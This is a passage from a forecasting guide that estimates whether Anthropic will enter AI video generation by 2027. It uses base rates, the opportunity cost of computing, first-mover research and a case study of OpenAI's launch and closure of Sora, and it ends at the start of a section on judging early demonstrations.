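| Reference class | Entries | Developer-years | Rate per year | Chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from January 1, 2023 | 2 | 8.1 | 0.25 | 23% |
| The same three, from Sora's first showing | 2 | 4.8 | 0.42 | 36% |
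| OpenAI and Google only, from January 1, 2023 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Anthropic only, from January 1, 2023 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.13 | 13% |

Measuring time from Sora's first showing assumes that no large developer was ready to sell video before then. That is plausible, but it raises the entry rate by leaving out more than a year in which no developer in the class entered.

OpenAI and Google can be classed as developers that released an image model before a video model. Anthropic has no image model, so it does not belong in this class. The class is also suspect because every developer in it has released a video model. Adding one more image developer that had waited two years without releasing a video model would cut the result from 40% to 29%.

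Anthropic's own history is the most relevant, but it contains no entries, and a rate of zero would mean an entry could never happen. The last row therefore uses a common correction that counts half an entry instead of zero. The resulting 13% depends heavily on that convention, since counting a whole entry would give 24%.

Even within one class, two entries are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The standard 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2 expected events, which puts the probability in the first row of the table anywhere from 3% to 61%. Including more products from Google and OpenAI would not narrow this range much, since each company can enter video for the first time only once. Adding more companies would help, but Chinese short-video platforms and specialists such as Runway have different reasons to build video models than companies that sell mainly text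 and code.

Choosing the class before calculating the rate is safest, because it is easy to find a class that supports an answer one already prefers. If two or three classes seem equally reasonable, the average of their rates is a sensible starting point. For the four rows above, the average is 28%, and a forecaster who gives Anthropic's history more weight than its competitors' would start lower.

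## Judging which developers will enter, and how early

The rates calculated so far treat all the developers in a reference class as equally likely to enter. But companies differ in what they would gain from a video model and what they would give up for it. They would mostly give up computing capacity, because a chip training or running a video model cannot do anything else at the same time.

### The opportunity cost of computation

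Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. For a developer considering a new modality, entry pays if

(*R* + *V*) / *C* > *b*

where *R* is the revenue it expects from the modality, *V* is the strategic value (whatever else the developer gains, in dollars), *C* is the cost of all the computing involved, including training and failed experiments, and *b* is the revenue that a dollar of computing brings in when put to its best other use.

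Anthropic's accounts give a rough figure for *b*. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the company's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. To see how high a bar $2.08 is, suppose Anthropic used $200 million of computing to train a video model and $0.03 to generate each second of video, then sold 10 billion seconds over two years at $0.07 each, Google's price for Omni 1.2 Flash. All of these inputs except the price are invented.

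1. Revenue is 10 billion × $0.07 = $700 million.
2. Computing costs $200 million + 10 billion × $0.03 = $500 million.
3. Each dollar of computing brings in $1.40.
4. At $2.08 a dollar, the same computing would bring in $1,040 million elsewhere.
5. Entry pays only if the strategic value is more than $340 million.

The video business in this example covers its computing costs but still fails the test, and how badly it fails depends on which figure is used as the bar. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts computing and infrastructure costs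 at $10 billion. These figures yield two lower bars.

| Bar | Revenue per dollar of computing | Strategic value needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average, second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 | $340 million |
| Average, third quarter of 2026 | About $1.70 | $150 million |
| Extra revenue divided by extra computing, second to third quarter | About $1.20 | None |

The last row comes closest to measuring what one more dollar of computing would earn. But it probably understates the value of Anthropic's alternatives, because some of the extra computing went into training models that will earn money later, and Anthropic blamed the loss largely on $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity on long contracts. The $2.08 is probably higher than it would be in normal times, because Anthropic had ordered that quarter's capacity 12 to 18 months earlier and demand then grew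 faster than it had planned for.

All three figures divide revenue by spending on all computing, including research. If a video product would take chips away from paying Claude customers, it would have to earn much more per dollar of computing to be worthwhile. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, or $6.84 per dollar spent. Video at $0.07 a second would bring in $2.33 per dollar of serving cost. The comparison matters because Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had.

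Revenue may not be the right measure of the alternative either. After reading the filing, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, the best other use of a chip is research that may not earn anything for years, and revenue doesn't measure its value. Lack of money explains very little, since Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to pay for the video model in the example hundreds of times over.

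### Customers, data, law and staff

For most developers, outsiders can only guess at the numbers in this test, but they can still learn a lot about whether *R*, *V* and *C* are likely to be high or low.

A developer's customers and distribution mainly affect *R*. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* reports that businesses account for 80% of Anthropic's sales. It forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. A consumer video feature from Anthropic would therefore start with about a quarter of Gemini's audience. Anthropic's strength is in large accounts, with more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. A video model for those customers would have to be useful in advertising, training or product design.

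Companies that already host video have an advantage in training data. Google has a huge supply of clips on YouTube, although owning the site does not settle every question about the rights to them. Anthropic would have to license footage or collect it from the web, which can lead to expensive copyright claims. A court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). A similar bill for video would be more than twice the revenue in the example above.

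Safety policy can directly keep a developer out of a modality, as when OpenAI held back Voice Engine because of the risk of misuse. For Anthropic, the effect seems to be mostly indirect. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported, based on a draft of the prospectus, that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers. A video programme would also compete for these resources. Anthropic's published reason for staying out is its priorities, not the risk of deepfakes, so better safeguards against deepfakes would probably not bring it in.

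A lack of video staff need not keep a rich developer out for long, because it can buy a company that has them. In March 2025 xAI bought Hotshot, a small company that made video models, and xAI added video generation to Grok that summer. Another rich developer with no video team could do the same in much less than a two-year forecast period, so a lack of job advertisements for video researchers is only mild evidence that a developer won't enter.

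### Why Anthropic has stayed out

In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that it does not currently focus on developing video and image generation models, although they are commercially attractive, according to the translation in Znews' *Lý do công cụ AI hàng đầu Claude không thể tạo ảnh*. It wrote this in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It presented these models as one of several business opportunities it is willing to forgo so that it can concentrate its computing on work it considers more important.

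Anthropic prefers to work on coding and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks). According to Znews, it gave two commercial reasons: these fields could have a large economic effect, and their results are relatively easy to check. A programmer can run a piece of code and see whether it works. Easy checking also helps with training, because a model can attempt millions of programming tasks and a computer can score every attempt. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable test for whether a video clip is good. Anthropic also gave a safety reason, saying that building agents helps it study how AI behaves with less human supervision.

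Dario Amodei had given a blunter version nine months earlier. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, Emma Tucker, editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal, asked him whether Claude's inability to make images and video was a weakness. Amodei replied that businesses had no real need for videos of cats riding donkeys or whatever else was popular. He accepted that generated images and video could help with slides and presentations, but said Anthropic could rent a model for that.

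The answer fits what he had argued in an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, that selling to businesses gives a developer a stronger incentive to make its models smarter. He said that raising a model's biochemistry from undergraduate to graduate level would matter little to 99% of consumers but a great deal to a drug company such as Pfizer.

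Anthropic has met part of the demand for visuals by having Claude write code. In April 2026, a month after adding charts and diagrams, it released Claude Design, which makes slides, prototypes and marketing material and exports them to PowerPoint or the design service Canva, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIデザインツール「Claude Design」発表 対話でデザインや試作を効率化* (2026). Claude Motion extended the approach to animation in October. The March release looks more like a substitute for image generation than a step towards it, which is how the headline of CHIP.pl's *Anthropic wprowadza interaktywne wizualizacje. Claude jest coraz bliżej generowania obrazów* (2026) presented it. These tools improve whenever Claude gets better at coding, with no separate model to train, and they cover much of the office work for which Amodei thought pictures were useful.

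Of these explanations, the one in the filing deserves more weight than the one in the interview, because investors can sue over false statements in a filing. But the filing describes what Anthropic is doing now and does not commit the company to anything in 2027. Pressure from new shareholders is unlikely to change the policy on its own, because a special share will give the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Those votes would also let the founders change the policy themselves without much resistance.

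The claim that businesses don't need such videos is the weakest part of the case. Runway sells video tools to businesses, and since October it has done so through Anthropic's own store. The argument that computing is scarce is much stronger, but it could stop applying. Anthropic has warned that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it, and its largest flexible contract, with SpaceXAI, should reach full capacity in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month. Spare capacity would make video easier to justify. But Anthropic could cancel that contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so it might respond to a surplus by renting fewer chips instead.

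These reasons justify lowering the 23% or 36% estimate, which came from classes that include OpenAI and Google. Using them to lower the 13% estimate would count them twice, because that estimate is based only on Anthropic's history, and they are presumably why Anthropic has not entered. To go below 13%, a forecaster would need a reason to think Anthropic is less likely to enter now than it was in 2023 or 2024.

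### Why other companies build video models

Google, xAI, Meta, ByteDance and Kuaishou each have a service on which huge numbers of people already watch video, and Anthropic does not. A video model gives their users more to post and their advertisers a cheaper way to make ads, so the company can gain even if nobody pays for the model directly.

Google has the widest range of reasons to develop video generation. It has put Veo into YouTube Shorts, it sells video generation to cloud customers, and Google DeepMind wants world models for training AI agents. Google also designs its own chips, which should reduce *C*.

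Video appeals to xAI partly because the social network X belongs to the same group, and partly because of its use in games. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, announced in October 2025 that the company's game studio would release an AI-generated game by the end of 2026. The opportunity cost of video is unusually easy to see at xAI, because the group leases chips to Anthropic under the SpaceXAI contract. Keeping a chip for video means giving up the rent on it, so the group must value video at more than the rent, unless it has more chips than it can lease or put to other uses.

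Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI-generated material would become a new category of content in the company's feeds. Meta opened a feed of AI video called Vibes in September 2025, but the first version relied partly on models from Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. Meta had a clear reason to offer AI video by then, yet it didn't need to have its own model ready to do so. A forecaster who treated a strong motive as proof that a company would soon enter could have been wrong about Meta.

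The two Chinese companies differ in emphasis. ByteDance offers its Seedance models inside its own editing products, including Dreamina, which is part of the CapCut family of video tools. Judging only from that placement, ByteDance seems to want to keep creators on its software. Kuaishou treats Kling as a separate business and reports its sales, which were more than 250 million yuan (about $35 million) in the second quarter of 2025. That was under 1% of the company's revenue, but Kuaishou has kept developing the model.

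Owning a video platform helps predict which developers will enter, but some enter without one. Runway and MiniMax did, and Amazon released its Nova Reel video model in December 2024 mainly for customers of its cloud service. OpenAI also lacked a video platform and tried to build one with the Sora app. When the app failed, OpenAI had no established video feed or video advertising business to justify the model's cost.

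### Whether video is a route to something more valuable

Developers disagree most about *V*. Some think that video leads to world models that can train robots and eventually contribute to general intelligence. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in 2025, it called world models a stepping stone towards artificial general intelligence because agents could practise in an unlimited range of simulated environments. Others think that coding and research will lead to general intelligence sooner, and that video takes computing away from them.

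Robotics provides the best evidence for the optimistic view. In *DreamGen* (2025), Jang and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities used a video generator to teach a robot in four steps:

1. They trained an existing video model further on footage of the robot.
2. They prompted it to generate clips of the robot doing tasks that nobody had shown it.
3. A separate model estimated which movements would have produced each clip.
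4. They trained the robot's controller on the clips and the estimated movements.

A humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours this way, although people had physically demonstrated only one task, picking up objects and putting them down. Companies are interested too. Waymo, the driverless-car company that shares a parent with Google, announced in February 2026 that it had built a driving simulator on Genie 3.

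Sceptics can point to Anthropic, which had no video model but whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue in the first half of 2025. A model that codes well also helps its developer build the next one. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. A video generator offers no comparable help with AI research.

There is also evidence that a robot can learn from video without a marketable video generator. V-JEPA 2, described by Meta researchers in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts of clips in compressed form, without generating pixels. After further training on 62 hours of robot footage, it could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories where it had never been trained.

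The optimists are probably right that video models can help robots, but this is a reason to do research and only sometimes a reason to release a product. OpenAI planned to keep the research when it withdrew Sora. Even if experiments proved that video models learn physics reliably, a company could use such a model internally without releasing it. An estimate of *V* for an entry should therefore count only what a release adds, such as user feedback or revenue that helps pay for the research. Research is more likely to get money at a developer whose owners also build cars, robots or games, and this makes a later release easier. Anthropic has none of these businesses, so the $340 million of strategic value in the earlier example would be hard to justify.

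### Entering first, following, renting or waiting

A developer that would benefit from video still has to decide when to get it and whether to build it. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, is the standard account of the advantages of moving early. They identified three main sources: a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets, and customers who find it hard to switch. They also explained that later firms can do better because they copy at lower cost, learn from the pioneer what customers want, and can exploit a change in technology when the established firm reacts slowly.

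All three advantages look weak in video generation. Technological leads have been short, with Google and OpenAI matching each other's releases within about four months. The scarcest asset may be video data, but the platforms had theirs before this competition began. Switching is easy because many customers choose from a menu of models, as Adobe's do in Firefly.

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tested the value of entering a market first in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993). Earlier studies had mostly found that pioneers kept large market shares, but their data left out firms that had failed and relied on surviving firms to say who had been first. Leaving out failed firms is the same error as leaving unreleased models out of a median lag. Golder and Tellis instead used historical records, many of them written at the time, to trace about 500 brands in 50 product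 categories.

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Share that failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |

An early leader is a brand that led its market while the category was first growing. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. The comparison with pioneers is biased in their favor, because only brands that had already succeeded count as early leaders. It therefore doesn't show that a company can improve its odds simply by waiting. The figures for pioneers are more useful, since they show that arriving first gives little protection.

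Golder and Tellis defined a market pioneer as the first firm to *sell* in a category, not the first to make a working model. In video generation, Meta and Google had working systems in 2022 but did not sell them. Among well-known companies, Runway has the best claim to be the pioneer. It was selling text-to-video generation in 2023 and is still in business. OpenAI came later, so Sora's closure is not an example of a pioneer failing, even though many people first heard of AI video through Sora. Google began selling more than two years after its first research paper and has the steadiest record.

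These few cases fit the finding that the order of entry matters little, but they are far from proving it. Most of the categories in the study were consumer goods, and the market for AI video is less than half as old as the average gap between a pioneer's entry and an early leader's. Still, forecasters have little reason to answer No because it is too late for Anthropic, or Yes because Anthropic must act before the market closes.

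Renting makes waiting easier still. Let *F* be the cost of training a model, *c* the computing cost of generating one second, *p* the price of renting one second from another company, and *N* the number of seconds needed. If computing is freely available, building is cheaper when *F* + *cN* < *pN*, or

*N* > *F* / (*p* − *c*)

With the earlier figures of $200 million, $0.03 and $0.07, a developer should build its own model once it needs more than 5 billion seconds of video, or about 1.4 million hours. If computing is scarce, though, each dollar of computing spent on video displaces *b* dollars of revenue elsewhere, and the condition becomes *N* > *bF* / (*p* − *bc*). With *b* at 2.08, the threshold rises to about 55 billion seconds, 11 times as many. Amodei's remark about renting therefore makes economic sense for a company that is short of chips, because renting uses the supplier's chips.

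Some companies rent another developer's model before building their own. In August 2024 xAI began offering images in Grok with FLUX, a model from Black Forest Labs, and that December it released its own image model, Aurora. If Anthropic started renting a video model, the news would be ambiguous evidence about whether it would build one. Renting would meet the immediate need, but it would also show that Anthropic's customers wanted generated video, and the company could judge from usage figures whether building a model was worthwhile.

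Timing also depends on by how wide a margin a developer passes the test. One that passes narrowly can reasonably wait, since the technology is getting cheaper and rivals' products will show how many customers are willing to pay. A company with a large video platform loses more by waiting, because its creators may get used to a competitor's tools. Early entries are likely to come mainly from these platform companies and from specialists such as Runway, which have no other product to rely on.

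## Reading advance signs of an entry or an exit

A developer's reasons for building a video model can stay the same for years, so they are a poor guide to when it will act. To predict timing, forecasters look for advance signs, which are public facts that tend to appear before an entry or an exit. The value of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears when the event is coming divided by how often it appears when the event isn't. Suppose 80% of developers license footage in the year before they release a video model, and 20% of other developers do so in a given year. The ratio is then 4, so a forecaster who learns of a licence should multiply the odds of a release within a year by 4. A sign that appears equally often either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the odds.

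### The signs and how far ahead they appear

Each row gives a case in which the sign came before the event and a case that would have misled a forecaster.

| Sign | Dated example | Time before the event | Case where it misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, then silence | Bill Peebles co-wrote the paper on diffusion transformers in December 2022, then joined OpenAI, which published nothing on his video work | 14 months before Sora's demonstration | Meta published Make-A-Video in 2022 and never released it |
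| Hiring and departures | OpenAI hired Peebles and Tim Brooks in early 2023 | About a year before the demonstration | Brooks left for Google in October 2024, and OpenAI released Sora two months later anyway |
| Acquisitions | xAI bought Hotshot in March 2025 | Four to five months before Grok offered video | Netflix bought a company that trains models for film-making |
| Content licences | Shutterstock agreed in July 2023 to supply OpenAI with images, video and music | Seven months before the demonstration | Disney licensed characters for Sora 103 days before OpenAI announced its exit |
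| Unnamed models in public rankings | "nano-banana" appeared in August 2025 | About two weeks before Google released it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Many people took "gpt2-chatbot" for GPT-5 in April 2024, but it was GPT-4o |
| Strings in app code | Names of unreleased voices appeared in Claude's iPhone app in April 2025 | About six weeks before Claude's voice mode | The same case, because another company apparently supplied the speech |
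| Computing contracts | OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025 | No clear lead, since contracts rarely name a modality | The same case: OpenAI closed Sora less than five months later for lack of computing |
| Executives' remarks | Fidji Simo warned OpenAI's staff about "side quests" in March 2026 | About a week before the closure | Disney's Bob Iger said in February 2026 that Sora videos would soon be on Disney+ |
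| Price and quota changes | OpenAI limited free use of Sora in January 2026 | Two to three months before the closure | OpenAI limited image generation in March 2025 because demand was too high |
| Fall in users | Sora's downloads fell 32% in December 2025 | About three months before the closure | Meta's Threads lost about 80% of its daily users within weeks of its 2023 launch, then recovered |

Most signs of an entry are by-products of the work. A company hires people, obtains data, trains a model and tests it, and outsiders may notice any of these steps. The earliest signs are of little help in predicting the release date. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how Peebles and Brooks joined OpenAI to build models that could simulate the physical world. A forecaster who noticed the two hires had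 good grounds to expect a video model, but no way to tell whether it would take one year or three. An unnamed model in a ranking is far more useful for dating a release, but it appears only days or weeks beforehand.

We can learn something from people's silence only if they used to publish. Anthropic's silence about video generation is equally consistent with a secret project and with no project.

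Several signs show that a company wants a capability, but not whether it will sell a model of its own. The voices in Claude's app were a correct sign of a coming feature, but Anthropic seems to have bought the speech from ElevenLabs, so the feature was not an entry into speech. Acquisitions can mislead in a similar way, because a studio can use the models it acquires on its own films for years and never offer them to anyone else. Netflix, for example, bought a company belonging to the actor Ben Affleck, at a price that Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* put at $600 million.

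Exits give fewer advance signs than entries because closing a product takes one decision and little preparation. The signs of an exit, such as falling use or tighter quotas, are also common in products that survive. OpenAI's exit from video is a good test of how much a forecaster could have learned from these signs.

### Sora from launch to closure

OpenAI released the Sora app on September 30, 2025. Jin and Toonkel found that some employees had doubts from the start because they worried about safety or thought a social app built around engagement would hurt the company's brand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the launch to that of ChatGPT. The Decoder recalled after the closure that he had also said OpenAI would discontinue the app if it did not satisfy users, an exit condition that few companies state so openly.

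The app topped Apple's chart within a week, although it was invitation-only. People could put their own faces into ten-second clips and, at first, use well-known characters almost freely. Studios objected, and OpenAI tightened the rules. TheWrap's *RIP Sora* reports that interest was already fading by then, and that the new restrictions made the clips feel more like a gimmick.

Downloads of the Sora app fell quickly. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) puts them at about 3.3 million in November and about 1 million in February. Windows Report's *OpenAI's Sora AI Video App Sees Sharp Drop After Early Success*, citing the analytics firm Appfigures, reported falls of 32% in December and 45% in January, to about 1.2 million. Downloads count only new users, but the number of people using the app also fell, from a peak of roughly a million to under 500,000, according to Similarweb data that Jin and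 Toonkel cite.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was rationing Sora. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reported that Peebles, who ran Sora, wrote on October 30 that its economics were "completely unsustainable". Particle.news' *Sora’s Compute Bill May Be $15 Million a Day, Analysts Estimate* noted that OpenAI had capped free use at 30 videos a day, was charging about $4 for ten more, and expected to cut the free allowance further. OpenAI limited free use again in January.

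In December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini gained ground, and Lebanon24's *نسخة ChatGPT Images المُحسّنة توفر تجربة إبداعية أسرع وأكثر دقة* relayed reports that OpenAI would delay or shrink some side projects. According to a press report reproduced in Low (2025), Simo, who led OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, were among those who wanted more resources for ChatGPT. But on December 11, OpenAI announced an agreement with Disney that seemed to secure Sora's future.

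Disney planned to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI, invest $1 billion in the company and become a major customer. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* described the licence as exclusive and three years long. According to OpenAI's announcement, the companies expected users to start making videos with the characters in early 2026, and Disney+ would show a selection of the videos. An expert quoted in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025) thought OpenAI had made itself "indispensable".

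The agreement committed the two companies to less than the headlines implied. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licence fee. A source told Axios that no money changed hands. A forecaster should give a licence much more weight once someone has paid for it.

Sora's prospects still looked mixed in March. OpenAI reportedly planned to put video generation into ChatGPT, and it was testing a version of Sora for companies, which Disney hoped to introduce that spring. But the week before the closure, the press reported that Simo had warned staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests" (quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*). She wanted OpenAI to concentrate on productivity, especially for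 businesses.

OpenAI announced on March 24 that it was closing Sora. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) relayed that Altman had told staff the same day that the company would shut all products using its video models and would not support video in ChatGPT. For a few hours, press reports disagreed about the ChatGPT plan. The Decoder noted that the Hollywood Reporter thought OpenAI still intended to add video to ChatGPT, while The Information had heard that OpenAI had shelved the idea. An internal memo then confirmed that ChatGPT would not get video.

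Even people close to the product did not expect the announcement. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* noted that the Sora team had promoted new editing tools the week before and OpenAI had presented new safety tools two days before. Many Disney executives had less than an hour's notice, according to Jin and Toonkel. Altman later said he had warned both Iger and Josh D'Amaro, Iger's successor as Disney's chief executive (Weprin, 2026, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Still in Talks With Disney*). Both accounts can be true if Iger and D'Amaro did not pass the warning on.

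### The attempt to revive Sora

The app closed on April 26 and the developer interface on September 24. OpenAI let customers spend leftover Sora credits on Codex, its coding tool. Altman said in early April that the company was still talking to Disney, but no new agreement was reported in the next six months.

Renewed interest in the technology came from outside OpenAI. In September, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, who co-founded the DreamWorks film studio, was starting a company with Peebles to train video models for filmmakers. The third founder is Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. News emerged in October that OpenAI might license Sora to the new company, and Infobae added that OpenAI would receive a stake in return. They had not agreed on terms or published a timetable. Later that month, The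 Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* mentioned the new company as part of a "quiet renaissance" in AI video but did not report a deal.

The talks are better evidence that a new developer will enter than that OpenAI will return. A stake would let OpenAI profit from Sora without using its own chips to run it, so a deal would weaken one of its reasons to reopen a video product itself.

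On November 4, OpenAI released Images 2.6, which lets ChatGPT users turn a prompt or a picture into an animated GIF. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) describes the results as silent loops, useful for mascots, memes and storyboards that people make before a complete video. The GIFs come from an image product and do not amount to a return to video generation.

### What Sora cost

Press coverage of the closure used two figures, $15 million a day and $1 million a day. They measure different things.

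The higher figure is an estimate by Forbes from November 2025 of what OpenAI spent on generating clips. Windows Central and Dataconomy (2025) give the steps:

1. A ten-second clip takes about 40 minutes of work by one graphics chip, and a chip rents for just under $2 an hour, so the clip costs about $1.30.
2. The app had 4.5 million downloads by the end of October. If a quarter of those people were active, it had 1.125 million active users.
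3. If each of them made ten clips a day, the total was 11.25 million clips.
4. At $1.30 each, the clips cost $14.6 million a day.

Forbes' estimate of the cost per clip is plausible. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought it reasonable, and it is close to the $1 that OpenAI was charging developers for a ten-second Sora 2 clip. Forbes' estimate of the number of clips is much more doubtful. It assumes more active users than the million or so that Similarweb counted at the app's peak, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether users made two clips a day or ten.

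The lower figure is a loss, meaning costs minus sales. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, but they do not say when. If it was early 2026, with 500,000 users, each user would have had to make only about 1.5 clips a day at $1.30 a clip to produce that loss, ignoring sales. Fewer users and lighter use could therefore account for the whole difference between the two figures.

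Sales were too small to matter. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success* put customers' spending in the app at $540,000 in December and $367,000 in January. The January total would cover less than nine hours of losses at $1 million a day. These figures exclude payments from developers and any ChatGPT subscriptions that people bought to use Sora.

*OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) also reported revenue of $13 billion. Over a year, $15 million a day comes to $5.5 billion, about a quarter of the loss, while $1 million a day comes to $365 million, under 2%. The lower figure deserves more trust because it came from someone with inside knowledge and did not depend on a guess about how many clips people made. *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (Semafor, 2026) still presented the $15 million figure as current at the closure,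 when the estimate was four months old and the app had lost half its users.

### Why OpenAI closed it

Friar told CNBC that OpenAI shut down Sora because it lacked computing capacity and had to make hard choices, but that the decision was "not a 'never'". Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman as saying that he loved Sora but needed to concentrate computing and product work on "automated researchers and companies".

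Jin and Toonkel also report the shortage and explain why it became urgent in March. OpenAI was weeks from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Anthropic was ahead in that market, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. The Sora team was about to train a new model for video in ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled it after working out the cost.

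A computing shortage explains why OpenAI had to cut something, but not why it chose Sora over image generation, which also uses a lot of computing. The other reason is that few people wanted Sora enough to keep using it or pay for it. By the opportunity-cost test, expected revenue from video was falling while the value of using the same chips for coding was rising. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that industry sources thought Sora had fallen behind competing models, so winning users back would probably have required the expensive training run that OpenAI cancelled.

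Copyright disputes and worries about the brand probably mattered less in the decision to close Sora. Both were at their worst in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI responded by changing the rules and signing a deal with Disney. The decision also involved more than video. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI announced the closure, it also stepped back from handling purchases in ChatGPT.

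Sora was losing money as a mostly free app for the general public, but the October talks suggest that OpenAI still thought the model could be worth something to professional filmmakers. Boing Boing's explanation that OpenAI realized Sora would never be profitable is therefore too strong.

### What a forecaster could have concluded on March 1, 2026

Suppose a forecaster was asked on March 1 whether OpenAI would announce by August 31 that it was withdrawing all its video generation products. The forecaster couldn't have used the exit rate of 0.29 a year calculated earlier, because it counts Sora's closure, which happened after March 1. By that date, OpenAI and Google had sold video generation for a combined 2.1 years without an exit. Counting half an exit instead of zero, the same correction as for Anthropic's entries, gives a rate of 0.24 a year and a probability of 11% over six months.

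The forecaster could then adjust for the signs already public. The ratios below are judgements, because nobody has counted these signs across enough closures to measure the ratios.

| Evidence public by March 1 | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads down by more than 60% from November to January | 2 | Many viral apps fade and survive, but Altman had said he would close this one if users were not satisfied |
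| Peebles's remark about costs, and limits on free use | 1.5 | Growing products run short of chips too |
| Cuts to side projects in December | 2 | The reports suggested that managers were already choosing between products |
| Disney's agreement, and Iger's remark in February | 0.5 | A company planning to leave video would be less likely to sign, but no money had moved |

The ratios multiply to 3. A probability of 11% is odds of about 0.126 to 1, and tripling those odds gives 0.377 to 1, or a probability of 27%.

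Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent, but heavy costs, weak use and a search for savings partly reflect the same fact. Giving those three rows a combined ratio of 3 instead of 6 lowers the answer to 16%. A forecaster who instead gave the Disney agreement no weight would get 43%. A forecast of about 25% would have been defensible, but anything above 50% would have needed information that was not public.

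Some facts that now look like warnings were weak evidence at the time. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, Traube, a lawyer, mentioned Disney's absence from OpenAI's latest funding round as a possible sign that the deal was failing. He also said that an investment of that size takes a long time to complete, which would explain the absence just as well. The $15 million estimate was public on March 1 but the $1 million figure was not, so a forecaster who relied on published costs would have overestimated how much cash OpenAI could save by closing Sora.

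The date of the exit was much harder to predict than the exit itself. If the 25% is spread evenly over the six months, the chance of an announcement by March 24 was only about 3%.

News later in March would have moved the forecast modestly. The reported plan for ChatGPT made a full exit less likely, since OpenAI could have closed the app and kept the model, and a likelihood ratio of 0.5 seems fair. For Simo's warning, perhaps 3 is right, because she ran the products and was telling staff to drop distractions. Together they raise the forecast from 25% to 33%. The new editing and safety tools should have had almost no effect on it, because product teams keep shipping until someone tells them to stop. The strongest evidence wasn't public before the announcement. OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each team received, and some were already surprised at how many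 went to Sora.

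## Judging what an early demonstration shows

Developers also know more than outsiders about their demonstrations, because they have seen everything the model produced and show only some of it. A forecaster can still learn a good deal in five steps:

1. Note what the outputs contain that earlier systems could not produce in any number of attempts.
2. Look for evidence of how often the model succeeds, such as a stated number of attempts or prompts that outsiders chose.
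3. Watch each clip slowly for faults, and read the developer's own list of failures.
4. List what the developer left out, especially editing, generation time and cost.
5. Write down what the released product will probably do, and compare the prediction with the product when it arrives.

OpenAI's demonstration of Sora on February 15, 2024 is a good case to practise on, because customers could test the product ten months later.

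### What OpenAI showed in February 2024

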